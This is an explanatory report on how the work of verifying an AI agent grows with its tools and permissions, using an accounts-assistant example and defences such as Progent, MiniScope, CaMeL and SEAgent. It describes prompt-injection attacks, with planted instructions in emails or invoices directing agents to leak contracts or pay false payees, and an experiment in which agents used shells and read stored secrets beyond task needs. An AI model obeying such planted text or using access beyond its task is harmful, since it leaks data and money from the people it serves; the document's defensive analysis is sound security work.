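# How the work of verifying an AI agent grows with the actions it is allowed to take

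## Permissions, autonomy and what has to be verified

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it do things like search files, send messages, change records and spend money. Developers call each of these functions a tool. A permission is a rule that lets the agent use a tool or resource, possibly only with certain arguments, such as payment amounts below a set sum. Each permission may make the agent more useful, but it also adds to what the agent could do wrong, and somebody has to check for that before and during use. The verification burden is the labour, computation, test runs and review time needed to reach a stated confidence that the agent stays within stated limits.

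*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. A growing share of those tools take actions. Connecting another one is usually quick, but working out what it changes takes longer.

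### The accounts assistant

Suppose a company gives its accounts department an assistant with five tools. It can read mail, search company files, look up suppliers, send mail, and schedule payments of up to 500 dollars. The managers want to rule out confidential files leaving the company and payments going to a false supplier. They are also considering giving the assistant one more permission, either to read a calendar or to run Python programs with network access.

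### The agent loop

An agent works by repetition. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the cycle for tools that run on the developer's own machines:

1. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, with the form of input each tool takes.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a structured request that names a tool and its arguments.
3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
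4. The program sends the longer conversation back, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

A run is one complete attempt at a task. If the accounts assistant is asked to pay an invoice, it might read the mail, look up the supplier and schedule the payment. In another run, it might search old files first.

The model never executes anything itself, so the developer's program is a natural place for an enforcement layer, meaning software outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call. This does not work for some tools, including web search and code execution, because Anthropic runs them on its own servers and the developer's program normally receives the calls only after they have finished. A company that wants to limit those tools has to use another method, such as restricting what the code can access.

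The loop that runs an agent takes only a few lines of code. A reviewer can read them to see how the program handles a tool call, but cannot tell from them which call the model will request next. That depends on the model's weights and on all the text in the conversation, including any email from a stranger. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps, whose code an analyst can read to work out why they need each permission. An agent in effect writes a new program for each task, so there is no fixed program to read, and random sampling means that the same prompt can produce different calls.

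Training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, and the probability that it holds depends on the inputs. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a guard that refuses unauthorised access 99 percent of the time leaves 1 percent to exploit. Attackers will look for the inputs that get through, so a success rate measured on ordinary inputs overstates the protection against them.

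The enforcement layer is ordinary code, so a reviewer can in principle establish exactly which calls it lets through. But the reviewer can only estimate how often the model requests a harmful call that the layer would allow. The more calls the layer blocks, the less the reviewer has to estimate about the model.

### Least privilege

The standard advice on limiting programs comes from the era of shared mainframe computers. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In their example, an airline might let a boarding agent print the list of passengers on a flight but not let a reservations agent do so, so police who wanted the list would have to ask the correct level of management.

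Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that it also gives privileged programs fewer ways to interact and leaves fewer programs to audit when misuse is in question. They did not quantify this, but it is an early statement of the idea that the work of checking grows with the breadth of permissions.

Saltzer and Schroeder called preventing all unauthorised use a "negative kind of requirement", which is hard to verify because someone must show that the designers anticipated every possible threat. A thousand correctly paid invoices are good evidence that the accounts assistant can pay invoices, but weak evidence about how it will respond to an email that nobody has written yet. Normal use does not expose unwanted access paths either, since normal users do not try them. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore wanted protection mechanisms small enough for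 people to inspect line by line, which is feasible for an enforcement layer but not for a large language model.

A list of permissions can understate what a program can do. For example, to find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever get at a certain file, a reviewer has to check whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make such changes, and so on. A program's authority is all the effects it can bring about, directly or through other programs, and it may exceed the permissions on the list.

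Least privilege is also difficult to apply to agents because it requires knowing the job in advance. An agent gets its job from a user's request, and the next request may require different permissions.

### Access-control lists, capabilities and the confused deputy

A system also needs a record of who may do what, and the form of that record affects security. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which let it overwrite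 the billing information because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

The rights in this case fit in a small table:

| | Statistics file | Billing file | User's output file |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | none | none | write |
| Compiler | write | write | write, on the user's behalf |

An access-control list stores the table by column, so each file has a list of who may use it. The compiler is on the billing file's list, so the write succeeds. The list doesn't show that the user, who has no right to the file, picked it as the target.

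A capability system stores the table by row. Each program holds its own references, and each reference names a resource and carries the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket". In Hardy's capability solution, the compiler holds one reference, to the statistics file, and a user who wants debugging output must supply a reference to the file that will receive it. The user in this case has no reference to the billing file, so they cannot direct the output there.

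The design goes back to the 1960s. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) count the supervisor program that Dennis and Van Horn described in 1966 among the pure examples. They argue that the two kinds of record look equivalent only on a static table like the one above. In a running system with access-control lists, a program can get the name of a resource from one party and the right to use it from another.

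Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources and could not specify which one it was using. The obvious repairs failed because checking for the billing file's name would miss other sensitive files in the directory, and banning the whole directory would block legitimate requests. The engineers added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s the last time he wrote it out.

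The debugging code in Hardy's example was correct when it was written, and became wrong when somebody else gave the compiler permission to write in its directory. Hardy observed that discovering the problem would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The work of checking that one new permission therefore depended on what the program already did.

Prompt injection means planting text in material a language model will read so that the model treats it as an instruction. A model processes its instructions and its reading matter as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable". Engineers can repair a conventional confused deputy, such as a compiler that is tricked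 into misusing its permissions. David C argues that with a language model they can probably only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and that they should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

Both outcomes that the accounts managers fear have this form. An outsider's email could contain hidden instructions to find confidential contracts and email them out, and the assistant would have permission to make every call involved. The false supplier resembles the billing file even more closely, since the attacker's invoice names the payee and the assistant uses the company's permission to pay. The 500-dollar limit applies to each payment but doesn't restrict the number of payments, so twenty payments could still cost 10,000 dollars.

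Capabilities would help with the payments if the payment tool accepted only references issued by the supplier look-up and the supplier records were sound. They would help less with the files, because the assistant has good reasons both to search files and to send mail, and a reference to a file does not determine which uses of that file are proper. Miller and colleagues themselves say that a program must keep track of what each authority is for, but a model under prompt injection cannot be relied on to do so.

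### Permission, autonomy and confidence

An agent's permissions, its autonomy and the confidence its owner requires are separate choices, though discussions of agent safety often treat them as one. The accounts assistant has permission to schedule payments of up to 500 dollars. That permission is the same whether a clerk approves each payment or the assistant schedules payments alone, but the assistant has more autonomy in the second case. For this reason, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separable from what the agent is able to do. The company might require 95 percent confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 pays a false supplier, or that fewer than one in 100,000 does. The second standard takes far more evidence, even though the assistant is the same.

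Limiting an agent's permissions and limiting its autonomy can prevent the same attack, but they require different amounts of work. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from a project that catalogues software security risks, describes an assistant that only needs to summarise mail but has a tool that can also send it. A malicious email leads the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. A tool or login that only allows reading mail would prevent the leak. Requiring the user to press "send" on every message would also prevent it, by reducing the assistant's autonomy while leaving its permissions unchanged. The company sets up a read-only login once, whereas the user has to review every message for as long as the assistant is in service. Excessive agency remains on OWASP's current list of risks for language-model applications, where it ranks third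 (OWASP, 2026).

### Kinds of check and when their costs fall

Four kinds of check are available to someone deciding whether to widen an agent's permissions.

| Check | What people examine | Cost at the start | What brings the cost back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of permissions | Tools, arguments and credentials, and what they reach together | Listing them and tracing the connections | A change in any tool, credential or connected system |
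| Behavioural tests | What the agent does in trial runs | Writing the cases and running them | A new model, new instructions or new tools |
| Proof | Whether the enforcement layer can ever pass a forbidden call | Stating the limits exactly and proving that they hold | A change in the enforcement code or the limits |
| Review during operation | Real actions, before or after they take effect | Setting up the process and training reviewers | Every action under review |

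Over a given period the total comes to

*total = S + cR + aV*

where *S* is the cost at the start, *c* the number of changes that force a re-check, *R* the average cost of a re-check, *a* the number of actions that people review and *V* the cost of reviewing one. If a clerk spends two minutes on each of 300 payments a month, review takes ten hours a month. A calendar tool would leave that figure alone, provided it led to no extra payments and did not make each one slower to judge. It would add to *R*.

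The middle term is easy to forget because the company does not control all the changes. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent's tool set can drift. An agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to mail or payments, or a tool's provider may rewrite the tool's description, and the range of possible actions grows without anyone deploying new code. They recommend fresh approval whenever someone adds a tool or changes the form of a tool's inputs, but do not estimate how much work this would take.

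### A question about growth

Increasing the accounts assistant's tools from five to ten would double the work of checking it if people could inspect each tool by itself. If they had to inspect every pair of tools, the number of inspections would be *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* tools, and would rise from 10 to 45. If they had to inspect every possible set of tools, the number would be 2ⁿ, and would rise from 32 to 1,024.

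The number of tools may also be a poor measure of how much there is to verify. Adding either the calendar or Python with network access would take the assistant from five tools to six. The calendar brings in more private information and, through invitations, more text that outsiders can write, but it adds no new way to send anything out. With Python and network access, the assistant could send files out of the company without using the mail tool, and no one can list in advance the programs it might write. For this reason, OWASP advises against open-ended tools when a narrower one would do.

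Hardy's compiler gives a reason to expect fast growth, because checking one new permission meant going back over all the existing uses. Saltzer and Schroeder's "firewalls" could slow this growth. If barriers ensure that each tool can interact with at most two others, five tools give at most five pairs to inspect, and ten tools give at most ten. It is unclear whether anyone can build such barriers inside an agent, because the result of every tool call normally goes into the same conversation and can influence the next call to any other tool.

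## Listing what the agent can actually do

Anyone deciding whether to widen an agent's permissions first needs a description of its action space, which is everything it could do with its current tools, arguments, credentials and reachable systems. The description needs to include more than the tools' names, because the same tool may be harmless or dangerous depending on its arguments and whose credentials it uses.

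### Five levels of detail

Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege at five levels, which also work as headings for an inventory:

- Tool inventory: which tools the model can see.
- Invocation: whether the current step of the task needs the tool.
- Argument: which object, recipient, file path or amount the tool accepts.
- Data: how much of the output goes back to the model, with or without sensitive fields.
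- Delegation: whether a second agent that takes on part of the task gets more authority than that part needs.

The argument level takes the most work, because login systems often specify little about arguments. A program usually gets permission to send mail through a scope, a label such as "email.send" attached to its access token, which doesn't limit the recipient or the content. Some scopes are even broader. Rijo (2026) notes in *Least-privilege access* that Google's interface for advertisers has a single scope, so a tool that only reads reports gets the same permission as one that changes bids.

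The reviewer also needs to know which account each tool logs in with and what that account can open. Suppose the inventory for the accounts assistant comes out like this:

| Tool | Arguments | What its login reaches | What the model gets back | What it can set off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Folder, search words | The accounts mailbox | Whole messages, including strangers' | Nothing |
| Search company files | Folder, search words | Every folder open to a shared service account, including contracts and payroll | Matching passages | Nothing |
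| Look up suppliers | Name or number | Supplier records, read-only | Addresses and bank details | Nothing |
| Send mail | Any recipient, text and attachments | Any address, in the company's name | Confirmation | Action by staff or software that trust mail from accounts |
| Schedule payments | Payee, date, amount up to 500 dollars | The company's bank account | Confirmation | A bank transfer |

Surprisingly, the file search lets the assistant read payroll, although nobody decided that it should. The search uses a service account, which is a login that belongs to software rather than to a person, and this account can open payroll because some earlier program needed it.

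The payment tool alone accepts 7.3 billion different calls (400 suppliers × 365 dates × 50,000 amounts from one cent to 500 dollars), so nobody could list every call the agent might make. The reviewer has to group the arguments by what matters, such as whether the payee matches the supplier record, whether the amount matches the invoice and whether the payment is due. These three yes-or-no checks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of call.

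In general, if tool *i* takes *m*ᵢ arguments and the reviewer sorts each argument into *k* groups, the number of kinds of call is

*k*^*m*₁ + *k*^*m*₂ + … + *k*^*m*ₙ

for *n* tools. The list therefore grows in a straight line with the number of tools, provided that new tools take about as many arguments as the old ones. It grows much faster with the number of arguments per tool. An extra yes-or-no argument on the payment tool would raise its 8 kinds of call to 16.

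### Permission and authority

The last column of the inventory is the hardest to fill in because it concerns authority rather than permissions. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the difference with two users, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he has the authority to read the file even though his permissions have not changed, so his authority depends on what she does.

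Permissions alone can still give an outer limit on authority if the reviewer assumes that every program along the way will do the worst it can. Miller and Shapiro point out that this method yields only a reliable "no" or a "maybe". For example, the managers might ask whether the accounts assistant could change a supplier's bank details. The assistant's look-up tool is read-only, so the answer is "no" if nothing else the assistant can reach can write to the supplier records. But if a purchasing clerk updates those records whenever the accounts department sends an email, the answer is "maybe".

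To turn "maybe" into a definite answer, the reviewer has to study how the clerk behaves. Miller and Shapiro argue that analysts should do this more often, since assuming that all programs are hostile had led researchers to declare workable security policies impossible. Their argument suits an enforcement layer, whose code a reviewer can read, but there is much less reason to rely on the behavior of a language model that reads strangers' mail. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission and authority, with bounds on current and eventual authority, but for a small programming language rather than a company.

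Delegation between agents creates the same problem. Surapani and colleagues describe a case where a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a hidden request for a payment. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit of the original task, and the finance agent pays. The payment service can verify the caller's identity but cannot detect that a stranger's message prompted the call.

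An agent can also get authority from the machine it runs on. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls this ambient authority, meaning the passwords, network access and system privileges that every tool inherits from its surroundings. An agent in a closed container may still be able to start an automated build that holds the passwords for the live product. An assistant with a company-wide login may fetch documents for an employee who has no right to open them. Both can happen without a software bug, and a list of tools would not show either one.

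Goel also ran a small experiment on an agent with five tools, the same number as the accounts assistant. One was a shell, which runs any command typed into it. In 4 of 10 runs, the agent used the shell for a job its file tools could have done. In a separate test with secrets stored in the machine's settings, the agent accessed them in all 10 runs.

Service accounts tend to hold far more permissions than they use. Rijo repeats a widely quoted Microsoft figure that organisations use under 5 percent of the cloud permissions they grant. The figure appears to come from Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which drew on risk assessments at more than 150 organisations and found that more than 90 percent of identities (the logins of people and programs) used less than 5 percent of their permissions. The 2023 edition put the share of granted permissions in use at 1 percent.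 Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* put it at 2 percent of 51,000 permissions, and rated half of the 51,000 as high-risk. The 51,000 must be kinds of permission rather than individual grants, because the report also counted 209 million identities.

These figures come from users of Microsoft's own security products and cover all cloud logins, not just those of AI agents. Even so, they are a reason not to build an inventory from activity logs, because a log of what a typical service account did last year would omit nearly everything it could have done.

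### One tool that contains the others

The count of agent tools mentioned earlier comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Stein also points out that an agent can do the same thing in several ways. ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a web browser if it has the user's login, or by running code if it has an access token. Removing the dedicated tool would shorten the list of tools, but an agent with the login or token could still open the same files.

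Developers can also split one broad tool into thousands of narrow ones. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes a test environment that replaces a few general-purpose tools with more than 18,000 task-specific ones. An agent with those 18,000 tools can't do thousands of times more than an agent with a browser and a shell, and it may well be able to do less.

The broadest kind of tool is an interpreter, such as Python, which runs whatever code it receives. Python may take up only one line on a list of tools, but an agent that can run it can read files, send messages, call other companies' services and start other programs, limited only by what the machine and its network allow.

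People who use coding agents routinely grant this kind of permission. In the command-line version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can write standing rules that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking each time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of active users had written at least one such rule as of June 2026. It also reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow an interpreter, for instance with a rule that accepts every command beginning with "python". Anthropic describes the interpreter rules as "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing everything.

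Anthropic does not say whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect allowed any command. Otherwise, just under half of them had, or about 24 percent of active users. Either way, a rule that looks limited to one program often amounts to no limit. Anthropic reports that the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

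In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call in place of the user. A standing rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code would let commands skip the classifier, so Claude Code ignores such rules in this mode. They remain in the user's settings and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, so an inventory of what the agent can do has to record the mode as well as the rules.

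### Measures of breadth

A good measure of breadth would let a reviewer predict how much there is to check before checking it. The number of tools predicts how many descriptions the reviewer has to read, but it counts a calendar and a code interpreter as one tool each, even though the interpreter lets the agent do far more.

Sorting the tools by type helps. Stein separates tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that change something outside the model, and also distinguishes narrow tools from general-purpose ones such as a browser. By this scheme, a general-purpose tool that can act widens the action space most. Such tools drove a rise in action tools' share of use from 27 to 65 percent between November 2024 and February 2026, with downloads as a proxy for use. Sorting by type is a quick way to flag Python, but two narrow tools of the same type can still differ greatly in what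 their logins can reach.

Howard, Pincus and Wing (2003) worked on a similar problem for operating systems in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. They scored versions of Windows by counting 20 kinds of feature that give attackers an opening, such as open network connections and guest accounts. Each instance adds a weight to the total. A background service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights, so one service can count about five times as much as another.

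In their results, switching on Microsoft's web server raised the score greatly on Windows NT 4.0 but only slightly on Windows Server 2003. An agent's owner needs this kind of answer, because the same addition can matter more in one system than in another. The ranking agreed with anecdotal evidence about which versions were more secure.

The method has gaps that carry over to agents. Its scores can be used to compare similar systems but mean nothing on their own. It adds up contributions separately, so a network connection counts the same whether or not the service behind it has administrator rights. Howard's original list of 17 features also left out scripting engines, which are interpreters built into other programs, and Pincus and Wing had to add them later.

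Manadhata and Wing extended the idea by weighing the damage an attacker could do with each resource against the effort needed to reach it. Heumann, Keller and Tuerpe (2010) considered the resulting metric generic, though perhaps slightly tailored to network hosts. Measuring effort may not help much for an agent that reads email from strangers, because an attacker tries to reach every tool the same way, by sending the agent an email.

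The damage an action can do depends on how far it reaches, whether anyone can reverse it and how soon anyone would notice. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, gave 3,264 tools a privilege cost from 1 to 10. This score combines authority, scope, persistence, sensitivity and whether the tool bypasses validation or approval. In one scenario, an agent has to record that an employee has a new manager, and any of six tools can do it. The three that go through the normal personnel system score 3 or 4. Writing directly to the employee database scores 8, and using master credentials to change every company directory at once scores 9.

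Of these measures, the bypass part of the score comes closest to measuring visibility, because the normal tools keep records that somebody might look at. A language model drafted the scores, and an independent person then rated 150 of the tools without seeing the model's scores. The two sets of scores were within two points of each other 88 percent of the time. The model and the person agreed 82 percent of the time on whether a tool reads, writes or administers, and most disagreements were about whether it writes or administers. The scores are therefore useful for ranking tools, but they are based on names and descriptions, so they would not show that a file search tool's login also gives access to payroll.

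### Open privilege

In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measure "open privilege", which is what an enforcement layer would allow beyond what the task requires. They use AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work. In one task, the agent reads a landlord's notice and updates the user's standing rent payment. An attacker has planted an instruction in the same notice to redirect a different standing payment. The legitimate and malicious calls use the same tool, so a rule that checks only the tool's name must allow both or block both.

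For each of 97 tasks, Sharma and colleagues generated calls that the task needs and calls that it does not, and put them to the enforcement layer one at a time. They weighted the unneeded calls by harm:

| Unneeded call | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reversible read or draft that affects only the user | 1 |
| Reversible action that touches a third party | 3 |
| Irreversible action that affects only the user | 9 |
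| Irreversible action that touches a third party or money | 27 |

The score is

*open privilege = weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all unneeded calls*

Suppose a layer faces ten unneeded reads and one unneeded payment to a stranger. If it blocks the reads and allows the payment, it scores 27/37, or 0.73. Counting every action equally would give 1/11, or 0.09.

A list of the right tool names for each task, with no limits on arguments, scored 0.355 and would have let through 99 of the benchmark's 609 attacks. A list that also fixed the arguments scored 0.002 and would have let through one. Sharma and colleagues wrote the second list from the tasks' known solutions, so no company could deploy it, but the comparison suggests that reviewers who check only tool names miss a great deal.

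They also tested five real defences. With the stronger of two models making the decisions, four of the defences scored between 0.08 and 0.11, too close together to rank with confidence. Claude Code's auto mode scored 0.30, but that score excludes the calls its agent refused to make.

The usual measures, attack success and task completion, do not show this. If the model ignores a planted instruction, the attack fails and the test counts this as a success for the defence, even though the enforcement layer would have allowed the call. Two of the defences, Progent and AC4A, had similar scores of 0.103 and 0.111, but agents finished 88 percent of their tasks under Progent and 51 percent under AC4A.

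The choice of weights is debatable, though the order of the defences stayed mostly the same under other weightings, even as the scores changed. A bigger problem for the accounts managers is that reading a confidential contract falls in the lowest class, with a weight of 1. Each call is also scored separately, so the score doesn't reflect unsafe combinations such as reading the contract and then mailing it. Scoring also requires tasks with known solutions, and the company doesn't know what its staff will ask for next month.

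All of these measures compare exposure and none includes the reviewer's time, so they can help predict where the work will be but not how many hours it will take.

### The calendar and Python compared

The table below applies some of these measures to the accounts assistant and its two proposed additions. The last row roughly adapts Sharma and colleagues' harm weights, which are meant for single calls, by giving each tool the weight of the worst call it could make.

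| Measure | Today | With the calendar | With Python and network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Tools that change something | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Channels to or from outsiders | 3 | 4 | No fixed number |
| Sum of harm weights | 57 | 58 | 84 |

The three channels today are incoming mail, outgoing mail and payments. Calendar invitations would be a fourth. The harm weights clearly separate the two additions, but they still understate the harm Python could do, because the scale stops at 27 and Python counts for no more than the mail tool.

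The calendar tool's entry in the inventory lists two arguments, a range of dates and a colleague's name. The reviewer has to find out whether the tool's login reaches one person's calendar or, through the shared service account, everybody's. The tool returns titles, notes and guest lists to the model, some of them written by outsiders. Calling it triggers no further actions. The entries for the other five tools stay the same, although text from an invitation could now influence how the assistant uses them.

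The Python tool accepts any program as its argument, and the rest of its line depends on the machine that runs the program. If the password for the company's bank account is stored on that machine, a program could bypass the payment tool and contact the bank directly, and the 500-dollar limit would hold only if the bank enforced it. If the service account's password is stored there too, a program could copy whole folders instead of the passages that the search tool returns.

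Running Python in a separate container with no passwords would close both of those routes, but the assistant could still find a contract with its ordinary search tool, paste the text into a program and have the program upload it. Preventing that would also require limits on network access.

A reviewer can therefore add the calendar by writing one new entry. To add Python, the reviewer has to list the files, passwords and network addresses available on the machine. The reviewer then has to recheck the other five entries, or twenty if the agent had twenty other tools, to see which of their limits a program could get around.

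## Cutting permissions to what the task needs

An inventory usually turns up permissions unrelated to the agent's job. Removing them before testing leaves less of the model's behaviour to estimate. Official guidance in Singapore and China now recommends least privilege for agents, although it is not yet a legal requirement.

### Ways to narrow an agent's permissions

The simplest way to cut an agent's permissions is to take away a tool or login. Noyan points out in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't hold, however it reasons. But when companies set up an agent, they tend to give it every credential its role might ever need.

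If the agent does need the tool, the developer can restrict its arguments. The accounts assistant has to send mail, but perhaps only to suppliers. Common toolkits such as LangChain and LlamaIndex let developers choose which tools the model sees, but by default they do not check the argument values of each call, so somebody has to add that.

A credential can also cover one task and then expire. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. With an older type of GitHub token, the assistant gets roughly 40 tools that work across every repository open to the user, and 16 of those tools can make changes. A token that can only read the one repository would be enough for this task, but the next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires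 writing code. The paper's proposal, which is still untested, is to give the agent a small permanent set of permissions and let it request temporary ones within limits set by its owner. Each temporary permission would expire at the end of its lease and would use up a budget, with more powerful permissions using it up faster.

A sandbox limits what an agent's programs can do on the machine where they run, and it has to restrict both file and network access. An agent with open network access could send out any file it can read, and one with free access to files could change the settings that limit the network. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) puts the agent in a compartment of seL4, an operating-system kernel, and connects it only to the functions its task needs. In tests on AgentDojo, the simulated office and banking tasks described earlier, planted instructions led the model to try 2,095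 calls to other functions, and the kernel blocked them all. But if the task needs the payment function, the agent can still pay the wrong payee, as it could under a rule that checks only tool names.

### Progent: rules on each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a rule check between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. Rules that forbid a call take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent then receives an error message and can try something else.

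One set of rules for every task would be too broad, so a language model writes new rules for each request. Suppose a clerk asks the accounts assistant to pay the latest invoice from a supplier called Hale Print:

1. The rule-writing model sees the request and the list of tools, but no mail. It allows the assistant to read mail from Hale Print, look up its record and pay it up to 500 dollars.
2. The assistant reads the email, which contains an invoice for 320 dollars and a hidden instruction to send contracts to an outside address.
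3. The rule-writing model, which now sees the email too, proposes an update. If the update only lowers the payment limit to 320 dollars, it takes effect automatically.
4. If the hidden text has misled the model into allowing outgoing mail as well, an SMT solver (a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can hold together) finds that the new rules permit a call the old ones blocked. The update then needs approval.

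Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent, with every rule update approved automatically to imitate a careless user. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. The initial rules accounted for most of the reduction on AgentDojo, where the rate was 2.5 percent without any updates.

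Only 6 percent of updates would have needed approval. Attack success fell to zero when a reviewer checked the initial rules and each of those updates. But Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer had strong security awareness, so the result doesn't show how well a busy clerk would do.

Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs, and the tests left out two such attacks, which steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. The accounts assistant would face the same problem if someone broke into Hale Print's mailbox and sent an inflated invoice. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports an outside run of Progent with hand-written rules. Progent scored 1.6 percentage points higher than that paper's own defence, a difference too small to show which is better.

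### MiniScope: permissions derived from a plan

Hand-written rules require security expertise, as Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, note. Other methods leave the limits to a language model, which they say gives no rigorous guarantee. MiniScope instead uses the scopes that online services already attach to their functions. It works out which scopes contain which others, and then looks for the cheapest set that covers the agent's plan. In outline, it chooses a set of scopes *S* that

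*minimises the sum of cost(s) over all scopes s in S, so that S authorises every call in the plan*

and asks the user to approve the result. If a plan only reads mail, and a scope for reading costs 1 while a scope for reading and sending costs 3, the first one wins.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether the lowest-weight set of permissions is the only one. In Google's catalogue, a function can list several scopes, any one of which is enough, and the developer chooses which to use. If two different sets would each be enough for a task, one might give access to all of a user's files and the other to all of their mail. MiniScope will choose between them using weights that somebody had to set.

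Scopes are also too coarse for payments. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that splitting them more finely would not help, because a scope covers a type of operation, such as starting a transfer, and cannot require the amount to match an invoice the agent has just read. The paper's system, PAuth, derives the permitted calls, including their arguments, from the wording of the task. On the paper's benchmark, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. Surapani and colleagues warn that dividing a request into permitted operations can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt could produce a request for more than the user intended.

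### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from the plan

CaMeL divides the agent into two language models. One plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone. The other extracts whatever the plan needs from emails and files, but cannot call tools. Hidden text in an email therefore can't add a step to the plan.

Text added by an attacker can still change the details of a step. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked it to let a daughter in, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access, but an attacker had added a different ID to the message, and CaMeL gave the attacker access. Similarly, an accounts assistant that plans a single payment could take a false account number from the invoice. Preventing that requires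 another rule, for instance that account numbers must come from the supplier records. The smart-home case is a single demonstration by the developers of a competing defence. It shows that the gap exists, but not how often attackers could use it.

Shi and colleagues say that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal structure and affects how many tasks it completes. Planning in advance is especially awkward when the steps depend on what the agent reads. If a clerk asks the assistant to do whatever the manager's latest email says, the assistant can't plan the steps from the request alone.

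Other designs fix the agent's permissions in advance and leave the plan open. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sets a limit on a coding agent's permissions for the whole task before the agent sees any project files or tool output. If the agent hands part of the task to a second agent, the second agent gets only a share of the permissions within that limit.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a design that hides risky tools from an agent until the task needs them and a trusted step has authorised their use. An email agent, for example, does not see the "send" tool until a trusted source has confirmed the recipient. In the paper's tests, planted instructions could not trigger hidden tools, and agents still completed tasks that legitimately needed those tools. The protection failed when text from strangers could set the confirmation, so a reviewer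 has to check every way of producing one.

### SEAgent: labels and forbidden paths

Ji and colleagues' own defence, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, meaning central rules that the agent cannot override. It labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output is personal. During a task, SEAgent records how information moves between tools and agents, and blocks a call if the path leading to it matches a forbidden pattern.

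One of the rules in their tests blocks sensitive write operations after the agent has read unfiltered material from outside. Another blocks outgoing mail after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. SEAgent allows anything that no rule forbids, so it may let an attack through if whoever writes the rules overlooks something. Progent blocks anything that no rule allows, so an oversight there may stop legitimate work.

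With SEAgent, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.14 percent to zero. Ji and colleagues measured its effect on ordinary work with a different benchmark, API-Bank:

| Tools in the task | Correct calls, undefended | Correct calls, SEAgent | Legitimate tasks blocked | Time, undefended | Time, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 74.7% | 0% | 10.8 s | 9.0 s |
| 2 | 79.3% | 71.3% | 0% | 10.4 s | 11.2 s |
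| 3 or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 5.1% | 15.5 s | 12.8 s |

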